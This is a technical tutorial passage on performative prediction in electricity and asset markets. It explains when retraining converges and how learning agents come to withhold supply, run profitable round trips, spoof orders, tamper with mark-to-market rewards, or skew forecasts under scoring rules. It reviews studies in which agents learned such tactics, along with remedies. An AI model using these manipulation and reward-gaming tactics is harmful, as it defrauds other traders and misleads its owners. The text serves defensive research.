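With wear costs of 0.2q² euros, the wear from the next megawatt costs 0.4q. A planner that treats the last recorded gap as fixed adds megawatts until this cost equals the gap. If the battery last traded q_t megawatts, the recorded gap is 60 − 0.2q_t, and the next plan is

$$q_{t+1} = \frac{60 - 0.2\,q_t}{0.4} = 150 - 0.5\,q_t$$

If the battery starts idle, successive rounds of retraining produce plans of 150, 75, 112.5 and 93.75 megawatts. Each plan is half as far from 100 as the one before and on the opposite side, so the plans converge to 100. At 100 megawatts the price gap is €40, and the best plan for a €40 gap is 100 megawatts, so retraining no longer changes the plan.

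The battery then earns €2,000. It would earn €2,250 at 75 megawatts, which the owner tried in the second round. Retraining moved away from 75 because that round's data showed a gap of €45, and trading 112.5 megawatts would earn more if the gap were fixed at €45.

### Stable and optimal policies

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this situation with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once policy θ is in use. For the battery, the policy is the quantity q and the data are the price gap, 60 − 0.2q. A loss ℓ(z; θ) scores the policy on data z, and here it is simply profit with a minus sign. The *performative risk* is the expected loss of a policy on the data that it generates itself:

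$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The policy appears twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the data. A *performatively optimal* policy minimises the whole expression, so it does best once its own effect on the data is counted. A *performatively stable* policy is the best response to the data which that same policy generates:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

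Here the data stay fixed while θ varies. In the example, 100 megawatts is stable and 75 is optimal.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can confirm stability from one policy's own data, but confirming optimality means comparing every alternative on the data that the alternative would generate (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the policy. When the battery trades at 100 megawatts, a backtest on the latest prices predicts a profit of €2,000, and the owner earns €2,000. Comparing predicted with actual profit would have exposed the flaw in the original 150-megawatt plan, but it doesn't reveal that the 100-megawatt policy earns 11 percent less than the owner could make.

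The basic framework assumes that a policy produces the same distribution whenever the owner deploys it. But electricity prices also move with weather, fuel costs and rivals' decisions, so a real retraining history would be much noisier than this one.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem says that retraining converges to a unique stable policy if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

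Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable policy by at most εβ/γ.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the policy. The theorem measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. Each extra megawatt narrows the battery's price gap by €0.20, so ε is 0.2.

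The *strong convexity* constant γ (not the discount factor, which has the same symbol) measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. When γ is large, new data shift the best policy only a little. All of the curvature in the battery's loss comes from wear, so γ is twice the wear coefficient, or 0.4.

The *smoothness* constant β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. If the gap widens by €1, the next megawatt is worth €1 more, so β is 1. The theorem also requires the slope to change gradually as the policy changes, which it does here.

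Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Without curvature, for example, retraining can jump between extremes even when the data respond only very weakly to the policy. A 400-megawatt battery with no wear cost would do this, because trading at full power would reverse the price gap, and the next plan would then trade at full power in the opposite direction.

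The inequality fails for a more durable battery. If wear costs only 0.05q², the planner responds to any gap with four times as many megawatts, and the update becomes 600 − 2q.

| | Wear of 0.2q² | Wear of 0.05q² |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| γ/β | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| εβ/γ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Next plan | 150 − 0.5q | 600 − 2q |
| Stable policy | 100 MW, earning €2,000 | 200 MW, earning €2,000 |
| Optimal policy | 75 MW, earning €2,250 | 120 MW, earning €3,600 |

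The durable battery has a stable policy, but retraining moves away from it. If the first plan is 210 megawatts, retraining produces plans of 180, 240, 120 and 360. If the battery can trade at most 300 megawatts, it ends up alternating between 300 and 0. At 300 the price gap disappears and wear costs €4,500, while at 0 the battery earns nothing, so the owner loses an average of €2,250 per round. The theorem predicts both cases, since each retraining halves the error in the first case and doubles it for the durable battery. Lower wear costs make naive retraining less stable, even though they are good for the battery.

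In this example, εβ/γ equals m, the fraction by which the price-taking plan would narrow the price gap. Retraining converges here exactly when m is below 1, so a developer who has measured m to judge whether a price-taking plan is safe, as in the previous section, also knows whether retraining will converge. Similar conditions on how strongly supply and demand respond to prices apply to whole power grids, which a later section covers.

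The theorem describes the worst case, so retraining may still converge when the inequality fails. It also doesn't account for the direction of the response. Because price impact works against the agent, updating the policy only partway can help retraining converge. If the durable battery moves a third of the way from its current trade to each new plan, it reaches 200 megawatts in one step. If trading more widened the gap instead, partial steps would only slow the divergence. Training on finite samples adds noise, so Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below γ/(2β) and guarantee only that the policy ends up near the stable one. The first battery's ε equals γ/(2β), so the guarantee doesn't cover it, but its response is simple enough that it would still settle near 100 megawatts.

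### Markets that respond in jumps

Real offer curves have steps, so a tiny change in a battery's offer can move the price a lot, and no finite ε exists. The 20-megawatt battery from the first section, for example, cuts the price from $120 to $80 once it sells about 15 megawatts. If it could earn $100 per megawatt-hour by keeping its energy for later, the planner would sell all 20 megawatts at $120, which would bring the price down to $80. The next plan would then sell nothing, the price would return to $120, and the cycle would repeat because no single quantity is stable.

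Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the condition on how the data respond. In their version of retraining, the owner fits each new policy to all the data so far, instead of only the latest batch, then deploys a random mixture of the policies from every round. The mixture is stable, meaning that no single policy would have done better, on average, on the data the mixture generates. With a strongly convex loss, the remaining error after T rounds is roughly proportional to 1/T.

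The proof uses *regret*, the difference between an algorithm's total loss and that of the best single policy in hindsight. Many online learning algorithms keep regret low even against an opponent who chooses each loss after seeing the policy. A market that merely responds to the policy is an easier case, so the same guarantee applies.

The durable battery benefits from this change. If each plan uses the average of all recorded gaps, including the original €60, the battery trades 300 megawatts in the first two rounds and 200 in every round after that. But stability does not ensure good profits. In the stepped auction, one stable mixture switches evenly between selling just under and just over 15 megawatts. The average price is then $100, which equals the value of keeping the energy, so the mixture earns nothing extra and no fixed quantity would have earned more on the recorded data. Yet actually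 selling just under 15 megawatts every time would earn an extra $20 per megawatt-hour.

Each round of retraining is also a live deployment, which takes time and can lose money. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments for convex losses to roughly the number of policy parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy required. The reduction is large for a bidding rule with ten parameters, but not for a neural network with a million, whose loss also isn't convex.

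The same paper shows that when εβ/γ is at most 1 and the theorem's other conditions hold, the average of their mixture is a stable policy, so the owner doesn't have to randomise. With wear of 0.1q², the ratio is exactly 1. Ordinary retraining then swings between 300 and 0 megawatts forever, while the new method would find the stable policy of 150. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that once the ratio is clearly above 1, finding a single stable policy can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

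### Finding the policy that earns the most

To find the optimal policy, a developer has to know how prices would respond to policies not yet in use. The first two rounds of the battery's retraining happen to provide this information. The gap was €30 when the battery traded 150 megawatts and €45 when it traded 75, so the slope is €0.20 per megawatt and the best trade is 75 megawatts. After retraining has settled, every round records 100 megawatts and €40, so the owner can no longer estimate the slope from recent data and has to vary the trades deliberately to measure it.

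An upper limit on the slope can be enough to rule out many policies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses the data from one deployment to put an upper bound on how well other policies could do. Suppose the battery trades 100 megawatts, the gap is €40, and the owner knows that the slope is at most €0.20. Cutting the trade to 20 megawatts would widen the gap to at most €56 and earn at most €1,040, so the owner can reject that policy without trying it. Trading 75 megawatts could earn up to €2,250, so it is worth testing.

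A model of the price response usually needs less data than such a search, but collecting more data does not remove the model's errors. The errors would be tolerable for this battery, because a slope estimate of half or twice the true value costs only 11 percent of the best profit, as the previous section showed.

Making small changes to the policy and keeping those that improve profit can also work. But Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative risk may be nonconvex even when retraining converges, so this search can get stuck at a local optimum. They also prove that stable and optimal policies are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For a 150-megawatt battery, this bound is 150 megawatts, while the actual distance is 25. The bound guarantees that the two policies are close only when prices respond very weakly to the policy.

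### Performative reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent's policy can change both its rewards and its *transitions*, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. For example, if rivals notice that a battery always sells at six o'clock and save their own energy for eight, states with a high price at eight become rarer.

Ordinary Q-learning can handle a price that depends only on the agent's current offer (see the first section). *Performative reinforcement learning* covers the harder case, in which the environment responds to the whole policy.

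Most of this research has aimed for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds optimal ones. The algorithm changes the current policy slightly in a random direction, then by the same amount in the opposite direction. It evaluates each version in the environment that version produces, and the difference shows which direction is better. It averages these estimates over many random directions and takes a small step towards the policy they favour. It can get as close to the optimum as the developer likes, but halving the error takes roughly 16 times as many evaluations. The guarantee also depends on adding a bonus for random behaviour, which must be large relative to the environment's response, so the result is optimal for profit plus the bonus.

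Chen and Huang compared the new algorithm with repeated retraining in a simulated environment with five states and four actions. The reward for an action was the probability that the policy chose it. Both methods started with a policy that chose all four actions equally often. In the environment this policy produced, every action earned 0.25 and had the same later consequences, so retraining never changed the policy. A policy that always chose the same action would have earned 1 per step. The new algorithm improved because it tested each policy in the environment that policy produced.

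Because the environment was designed to make retraining get stuck, the test shows that this can happen but not how often it would in a market. The algorithm used about 800,000 policy evaluations, which would take about 2,200 years in a live market at one a day. In practice, the algorithm needs a simulator, and the policy can only be as good as the simulator's model of how the market responds.

In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks how much of Farina and Perdomo's result carries over to reinforcement learning. A mixture of policies is *globally stable* if no other policy would have done better on average in the environments that the mixture produced. It is *locally stable* if no small change to the policies would have helped. Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability no matter how the environment responds. In each state, it raises the probability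 of actions with high estimated value, and it makes larger changes in states that the agent visits often.

Sometimes no mixture of policies is globally stable. In a simple version of Mandal's counterexample, the agent chooses between two actions twice. One action is safe both times, and the other ends the attempt with nothing. The safe action is always whichever one leaves the deployed policy worse off. A mixture of policies that choose almost evenly, with half leaning slightly each way, succeeds about a quarter of the time. Changing only one of the two choices doesn't help on average. Choosing the same action both times would have succeeded half the time in the recorded environments, but deploying that policy would make the other action safe. The owner therefore keeps finding an improvement in the data that disappears on deployment.

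Mandal shows that mixtures can get close to global stability if transitions vary only within a limited range, with a remaining error that depends on the range. This guarantee is weak for agents that look far ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, yet the permitted error exceeds 100 unless the probabilities of the next state shift by less than about 0.0001 in total. Mandal also proves that some error is unavoidable with limited data, but that minimum is tens of thousands of times smaller than the permitted error, so the smallest achievable error is unclear.

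The result makes no assumption about how rewards respond to the policy. If a battery's state contains only its stored energy and the time of day, and its trades affect only current prices, the policy doesn't change the transitions and the leftover error disappears. Most developers would want to add recent prices to the state, which brings the error back.

Local stability also extends to several agents learning at once. But Mandal defines the mixture over the agents' joint policies, so all the agents would have to draw their policies from the same round. Separately owned bidders could hardly arrange this without communicating. The theory also assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn each time, but rivals that adapt slowly would probably respond to the agent's average behaviour instead.

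### Counting price impact teaches an agent to withhold

The optimal policy is the better target for the battery's owner, who earns €250 more at 75 megawatts than at 100. But the owner earns more by withholding 25 megawatts to keep the price gap wide.

Suppose the price gap measures what the power system saves by moving one more megawatt-hour from the cheap hour to the expensive one. At 100 megawatts, the last megawatt-hour saves €40 and costs €40 in wear, so the total benefit is at its maximum. Retraining a price taker has led to the result that economists expect from perfect competition. Compared with 100 megawatts, at 75 megawatts the owner gains €250 and other buyers and sellers together lose about €438, so the total benefit falls by about €188.

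A test for supra-competitive prices would not find this, because 75 megawatts is the competitive benchmark for a single battery facing fixed offers.

Competition removes most of the incentive to trade less. If the ten separately owned batteries from the previous section retrain as price takers, each ends up trading 10 megawatts. If each maximises its own profit instead, it trades 9.7 megawatts, only about 3 percent less. Training all ten for their combined profit restores the full 25 percent reduction.

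### Performative power and market power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm could change other people's behaviour or circumstances through its algorithm:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\left(z(u),\, z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

U is the set of participants, z(u) is participant u's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. *Performative power* is the largest average change any available action could cause. If the data are the price gap that every participant faces, an idle 150-megawatt battery has a performative power of €30 per megawatt-hour, half the original gap, while each of ten 15-megawatt batteries has €3 per megawatt-hour.

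Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power sets an upper limit on what it can gain by steering the data instead of just fitting them. A firm with very little power, which they compare to a price taker, can do no better than optimise on current data. In their model, a monopoly has the most power, while competition and outside options reduce it. Two firms whose services are perfect substitutes have none, because participants can switch. This result would not carry over directly to electricity, where sellers have limited capacity and buyers may need every seller in a peak hour.

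Unlike the residual demand measure in the previous section, performative power doesn't require a model of supply and demand. The effect of any one action gives a lower bound on performative power, which an investigator can estimate by experiment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner sketch such an estimate for Google by combining experiments on search rankings with assumed traffic shares, and conclude that Google could influence about 30 percent of the traffic to a comparison-shopping site. Residual demand is probably more useful for an electricity generator whose rivals' bids are public, since it shows directly how much the generator would profit from withholding supply.

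Like residual demand, performative power doesn't show whether a firm uses its ability to move prices. A large battery has the same performative power whether it is trained as a price taker or trained to account for its price impact.

### What a designer can choose

The table compares four training targets for the first battery. The last column shows the net benefit to all other buyers and sellers, again assuming that the price gap measures what the system saves.

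| Training target | Trade | Owner's profit | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the original €60 gap | 150 MW | €0 | €2,250 |
| Stable policy | 100 MW | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Profit, with half the price impact counted | 86 MW | €2,204 | €735 |
| Profit, with all the price impact counted | 75 MW | €2,250 | €563 |

Training once on the original prices is a poor choice for everybody. The battery earns nothing, so no owner would keep running it, and while it runs, others gain less than the owner gives up.

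The stable policy seems a sensible default when m is small. In this example it costs the owner a fraction m²/(1 + m)² of the best possible profit. At m = 0.05 that is about 0.2 percent, which is too little to justify training an agent to exploit its effect on prices. At m = 0.5 it is 11 percent, and many owners would object. Counting half the price impact is a compromise in that case. It gives up only 2 percent of the best profit and reduces the withholding from 25 megawatts to about 14.

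A developer can find the stable policy in a simulator, without the swings in the live market. The simulator holds prices fixed while the policy trains, then recalculates them with the price impact included, and repeats this until neither the policy nor the prices change. Small steps help if m is large. The agent still gets an accurate profit forecast, but it has no reason to learn to move prices, because they stay fixed while it trains. A developer who picks a simulator that reclears the auction after every action loses this safeguard, perhaps without noticing.

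An owner can also undo the effect of price-taker training by the way they select policies. The first four rounds of live retraining earned €0, €2,250, about €1,690 and about €2,110. An owner who kept the most profitable version would choose the one from the second round, at 75 megawatts. The battery would then withhold supply even though every version had been trained as a price taker.

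## Checking whether an agent can earn reward by distorting prices

The battery in the previous section raised its profit by trading less than a price taker would. An agent can also gain from trades whose only purpose is to move a price. Whether training teaches it to do this depends on how prices respond to trades and how the developer calculates the reward.

### Paper gains, real cash and self-fulfilling forecasts

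Suppose a trader holds 1,000 units and makes a few late purchases that raise the closing price by 0.5. If its reward is based on *mark-to-market* value, which counts holdings at the latest market price, the trader records a gain of 500. The price falls back when the trader sells, so the 500 never becomes cash.

The late purchases also cost money. According to *Meta-CTA Trading Strategies and Rational Market Failures* (2022), buying and reselling to lift a price pays on paper if the price rise times the existing holding is at least the cost per unit times the number of units traded. Suppose a trader buys and resells 100 units at a loss of 2 each, and this raises the paper value of its existing holding by 500. The reward records a gain of 300, although the owner has lost 200.

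Other distortions earn real cash. If the 1,000 units were contracts that paid out at the closing price, the owner would keep the 500 and the counterparty would lose it.

A forecaster can earn reward by distorting prices without trading. If it is rewarded for accuracy and many traders follow its forecasts, predicting a price rise may cause enough buying to make the prediction come true.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines *reward tampering* as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. This includes changing the reward function or the information that goes into it. The definition excludes gaming, where the agent finds an unintended way to score well but leaves the process intact. By this definition, the paper gain is tampering, because the owner wants wealth and the agent has corrupted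 the price that measures it. In the contract and forecast cases, the agent faithfully pursued a badly chosen reward, since the cash did arrive and the forecast was accurate. Better measurement can therefore fix the paper gain but not the other two cases.

### Round trips and the shape of price impact

A round trip is a useful test because an agent with no information about future prices should not be able to profit from one. Suppose the price starts at 100, and an agent buys 1 unit in each of four periods, then sells 2 units in each of the next two. Temporary impact raises the agent's trade price by 0.5 per unit bought and lowers it by 0.5 per unit sold. Each trade also has a permanent impact on the price of later trades. The table compares a permanent impact equal to the volume traded with one equal to the square root of volume. Book profit is cash plus holdings at the market price, minus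 the starting cash.

| Period | Trade | Price per unit (impact = volume) | Book profit | Price per unit (impact = √volume) | Book profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 1 | 100.50 | 0.50 | 100.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Buy 1 | 101.50 | 2.00 | 101.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | Buy 1 | 102.50 | 4.50 | 102.50 | 4.50 |
| 4 | Buy 1 | 103.50 | 8.00 | 103.50 | 8.00 |
| 5 | Sell 2 | 103.00 | 2.00 | 103.00 | 3.17 |
| 6 | Sell 2 | 101.00 | 0.00 | 101.59 | 1.17 |

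The four units cost 408 under both impact rules. When permanent impact equals volume, the agent sells them for 408 and makes no profit. When permanent impact equals the square root of volume, the first sale lowers the price by 1.41 instead of 2, so the agent sells the units for 409.17, a profit of 1.17. A simulator that stopped after period 4 and valued holdings at the market price would record a profit of 8 under either rule.

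Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define price manipulation as a round trip with positive expected profit. They prove that if price impact does not change over time, manipulation is impossible only if permanent impact is proportional to volume. If small trades move the price more per unit than large ones, a trader can buy in small lots and sell in large ones, as in the example. If large trades move it more per unit, the trader can buy in large lots and sell in small ones. Repeating the pattern makes it profitable, because the gain grows with the square of the number of trades, while trading costs grow only linearly.

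Temporary impact can have other shapes, but it has to be large enough to prevent profitable price manipulation. Huberman and Stanzl show that permanent impact proportional to trade size is safe if the immediate price change the trader pays is at least half the permanent one. The example is exactly at this minimum because each trade goes through at the average of the prices before and after it, so every round trip breaks even.

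Raising the temporary cost does not reliably remove the profit under square-root price impact. At 0.6 per unit, the round trip in the table loses 0.03. But if the agent halves all its trades, it earns 0.74, because temporary costs fall by 75 percent while the gain from moving the price falls by only 65 percent.

In real markets, impact also fades. *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (Lee, 2026) shows that whether manipulation is then possible depends on the order of two steps in the model. If a simulator takes the square root of each trading rate and then lets the effect fade slowly as a power law, some round trip makes money, whatever the exponent of the decay. If it instead adds up past trades, giving older ones less weight, and then takes the square root of the total, no round trip makes money. Manipulation in the first kind of simulator can be prevented by adding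 both a bid-ask spread and a cost that grows with the square of the trading rate, if they are large enough. The squared cost alone is not enough, and neither is the spread alone if trading speed is unlimited. In the example with a temporary impact of 0.5, an extra cost of about 0.27 per unit traded makes this pattern unprofitable at any size.

*A Fully Consistent, Minimal Model for Non-linear Market Impact* (Donier, Bonart and colleagues, 2014) derives the square-root law described earlier from a model of the order book and proves that the model is free of price manipulation. The law is therefore not evidence that traders can profit by manipulating prices in real markets. A developer whose agent finds a profitable round trip should first suspect a flaw in the simulator. The flaw still matters, because the agent may try the same trades in the real market.

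A market with proportional impact can also be manipulated if its liquidity changes over time. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, each unit traded moves the price by 1 in the first two periods but does not move it in the third. Buying 3 units in each of the first two periods and selling all 6 in the third earns 9. An agent could similarly learn to buy when a market is thin and sell when it is deep. *Optimal attacks* describes another way to profit that works even if every round trip has a nonnegative expected execution cost. If a rule forces other traders to buy or sell when a sampled price reaches some level, an agent can push the price to that level and profit from the forced trades.

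### A learning agent in a market open to manipulation

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a simulated market where profitable round trips exist and tested whether a learning agent would find them. They used the Almgren–Chriss model, but with a permanent impact of 0.0001 times volume to the power 0.1. This curve is much flatter than a square root, so the largest trade allowed, 15 units, moves the price only 1.3 times as far as a trade of 1 unit. Temporary impact is 0.0003 per unit, and each round trip lasts 21 steps.

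The agent used DDPG, an algorithm that trains one neural network to choose trades and another to estimate their value. Its only inputs were its holding, the time step and the price, and it trained on 500 simulated episodes. The comparison method was given the correct form of the model but not the values of the three impact parameters. It estimated these from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each traded at a constant speed, and then computed the best round trip numerically. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested each strategy on 1,000 new simulations. They repeated the comparison method's procedure, including the estimation, 100 times because its results depended heavily on which orders were used.

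The table gives average final cash in units of 0.0001. An asterisk marks a profit significant at the 5 percent level. The rival's averages have no asterisks because they combine 100 separate tests.

| Strategy | High volatility (0.0168) | Middle (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical optimum, true parameters | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| Best strategy with two trading speeds, true parameters | 32 | 14 | 13* |
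| Rival with 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Rival with 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Learning agent | 11 | 5* | 5* |

The researchers set only the high-volatility level from real data, using Microsoft shares in April 2018. At that level, no strategy made a significant profit, and the rival often lost significantly. At middle volatility, the agent made a small but significant profit, while the rival with the same number of training runs lost money. With 5,000 orders, the rival roughly broke even, and its result differed significantly from zero in only 5 percent of repetitions, about the rate expected by chance. At low volatility, the rival with 5,000 orders beat the agent, but it used ten times as much data.

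In this model, higher volatility makes a fixed strategy's profit harder to detect, for both a learning trader and a researcher running tests, but does not change the expected profit. At the high volatility level, even someone using the numerically optimal strategy would need roughly 50,000 round trips to tell its profit from luck.

The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last step. By the researchers' formula, the best constant-speed version of this strategy earns about 0.0005, which matches the agent's result. But the training reward makes it doubtful that the agent discovered price impact. As printed, the reward credits the agent with the price when it buys, although buying costs cash. Tsaknaki and colleagues report that with the sign reversed, the agent sells first instead. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trade 20 steps later counts for 82 percent as much. An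 agent could therefore gain by making the credited trades early and the opposite trade at the end, even if its trades never moved the price.

A developer can check for this by training the same agent in a market with proportional impact, where no round trip makes money. If the agent still buys for 20 steps and then sells everything, the reward is probably the cause. The experiment shows that training an agent to seek profit can produce a manipulative policy after only 500 episodes, regardless of what the agent understood about the market.

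### Agents that learned to spoof

*Spoofing* means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave a reinforcement learning agent spoofing as a ready-made action and assumed its effect on the market. Their model can show when a trader would choose to spoof, but not whether it would discover spoofing by itself. The model also counts holdings at market value, so it doesn't separate paper gains from cash. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm found a pump-and-dump strategy by itself in an artificial market. The strategy exploited simulated traders who follow trends.

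*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether an agent would learn to spoof by combining ordinary actions. The simulated market had 1,010 other traders, ten of which predicted short-term price moves from the balance of buy and sell orders. The Q-learning agent's reward was its realised gain or loss whenever it closed a position, minus a small fee for each request to the exchange.

When the agent could only buy at once, sell or wait, it earned an average of $405 a day. When it could also place and cancel orders below the market price, it earned between about $24,000 and $121,000, depending on the order size. Most of this money came from the traders that watched the order book. A neural network trained to recognise spoofing gave the agent's actions an average score of 0.755 out of 1, compared with 0.842 for a policy Byrd wrote to spoof and zero for an honest one.

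Studies like these show that an ordinary profit reward can be enough to produce spoofing. Because they used simulated markets with traders that were easy to fool, they don't show how often this would happen on a real exchange. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding from them that spoofing by agents arises often.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Software that schedules batteries often relies on a separate price forecaster. The developer usually scores the forecaster's accuracy with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that this guarantee fails if the forecast affects the outcome.

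In one of Chan's models, an event has probability p before the forecast. A forecast of p̂ moves the probability to αp̂ + (1 − α)p, so α measures the forecast's influence. An audit imposes an expected penalty of c times the squared gap between p̂ and p. With a squared-error score, the forecaster does best by reporting

$$\hat{p} = p + \frac{\alpha(2p-1)}{2 + 2c - 4\alpha}$$

as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. For example, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that tomorrow's price exceeds some level, α is 0.2 and there are no audits. The best forecast is then about 77 percent, which raises the actual chance to about 71 percent. The forecaster gains because more extreme events are easier to predict. If α is above 0.5, it does best by forecasting 0 or 100 percent.

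Batteries would probably have the opposite effect, since a confident forecast of an evening price spike draws out stored energy and makes the spike less likely. In Chan's second model, where confident forecasts pull the probability towards 50 percent, the forecaster does best by understating the probability of likely events.

Audits reduce misreporting but don't eliminate it. With c = 1, the best forecast in the example is 72.5 percent. Chan proves that no strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal in these models at any finite audit cost, except at special values such as 50 percent. Flat pay with a penalty for misreporting makes honesty optimal, but the auditor has to know what the probability was before the forecast. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on software.

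### Testing for hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study how an algorithm's behaviour can change the data it later receives, which they call *auto-induced distributional shift*. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. Price-taker training, for example, hides the incentive to move prices. Krueger and colleagues designed two small tests of whether a training method keeps such incentives hidden.

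In one reinforcement learning test, the agent chooses at every step whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The discount factor is zero, so an agent that follows its training objective should never cooperate. In a market, a comparable action would be a trade that loses money but improves the price of the next trade.

A standard learning algorithm passed the test on its own but often failed when combined with *population-based training*, which trains many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that cooperated tended to score higher, so the selection step spread their behaviour even though each agent was training only for its immediate reward. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more likely.

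Q-learning can fail without any selection. In three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that cooperates on one step has usually cooperated on the step before, so it credits the current action with the reward from the previous one.

Their supervised learning test for forecasters is similar. The best forecast of two random quantities is zero for both, but forecasting more than 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable in the next step. The forecaster fails if it accepts a worse score now to make the next step easier.

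A developer should therefore test the whole training process, including any step that chooses between versions. An owner who keeps the most profitable version by hand is selecting in the same way as population-based training. The first battery from the previous section would make a good test. Price-taker training should end near 100 megawatts, so a drift towards 75 shows that the incentive to withhold is affecting the process.

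Krueger and colleagues also propose *context swapping*, which rotates agents through separate copies of the environment so that another agent receives the benefit of any investment. It brought failures in both tests close to the normal level, although with ten agents and selection at every step, some agents still cooperated as much as 20 percent of the time. Context swapping did not work well in their simulation of news recommendation. It also requires copies that do not affect one another, so rotating agents between batteries in the same electricity market would not be enough.

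### Taking the price effect out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes the agent's objective to remove the incentive to manipulate. The developer identifies a *delicate* part of the environment, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. One of the paper's examples is the market price of an asset, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal. A *path-specific objective* then rewards the agent only for effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. To do this, the developer calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed under some default behaviour.

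For the round trip in the table, the natural default is not to trade. The market price then stays at 100 in the reward calculation, and only temporary impact remains. The round trip scores −6 under either shape of permanent impact, so the agent has no reason to make it. The agent can still respond to price changes that other traders cause.

The default has to suit the task. If a battery's reward is calculated from the prices that would occur if it stayed idle, the first battery trades 150 megawatts and earns nothing, because the objective ignores both the cost and the benefit of moving the price. If the default is the battery's previous policy, updated after each round of training, the method becomes the retraining procedure from the previous section, which settles at 100 megawatts under the conditions given there.

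The developer cannot learn from experiments alone what would have happened under the default, except for one-step effects, and so needs a simulator or further assumptions. The agent can also still move the price as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the news simulation and found that it reduced the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, a large buyer with no incentive to raise a price will still raise it by buying.

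### What each remedy leaves open

| Remedy | What it can stop | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only realised cash | Paper gains | Profitable round trips, spoofing, contracts that pay out on a price the agent can move |
| Value holdings at what they would sell for | Paper gains, if the impact estimate is right | Any manipulation that earns cash |
| Use a benchmark the agent cannot move | Paper gains and self-fulfilling forecasts | Profits from the agent's own trades |
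| Penalise behaviour that resembles known spoofing | Tactics like those in the examples | New or disguised tactics |
| Use a path-specific objective | Reward from moving the price | Side effects, and overtrading if the default is poorly chosen |

Realised cash is the simplest reward, but it did not stop Byrd's agent from learning to spoof. It can also hide losses, because an agent whose losses count only when it sells has a reason never to sell a losing position. The developer should therefore require the agent to end each training episode with no holdings, or include the value of any remaining holdings in the reward.

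Liquidation value includes the agent's own effect on the price when it sells. In the round-trip example with proportional impact, the four units have a market value of 416 but a liquidation value of 408, so the paper gain of 8 disappears. If the developer underestimates both kinds of impact by half, a paper gain of 4 remains. Under square-root impact, liquidation value also depends on the assumed selling plan. Selling two lots of 2 brings in 409.17, compared with 408 for selling all four units at once. A battery simulator also creates paper gains if it values stored energy at the latest price, because charging raises that price.

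A benchmark helps only if it replaces a price that the agent can influence. Valuing holdings at a price set before the agent started trading removes the reward for pushing up the closing price, but the valuation goes out of date as the market moves. Subtracting a fixed benchmark from trading profit doesn't help, because it lowers every strategy's reward by the same amount, so a round trip that ranked first still does. For a forecaster, the developer could withhold some forecasts at random and score only those. The forecaster then can't influence the outcomes that determine its score, but it learns to predict a market in which nobody acts on its forecasts.

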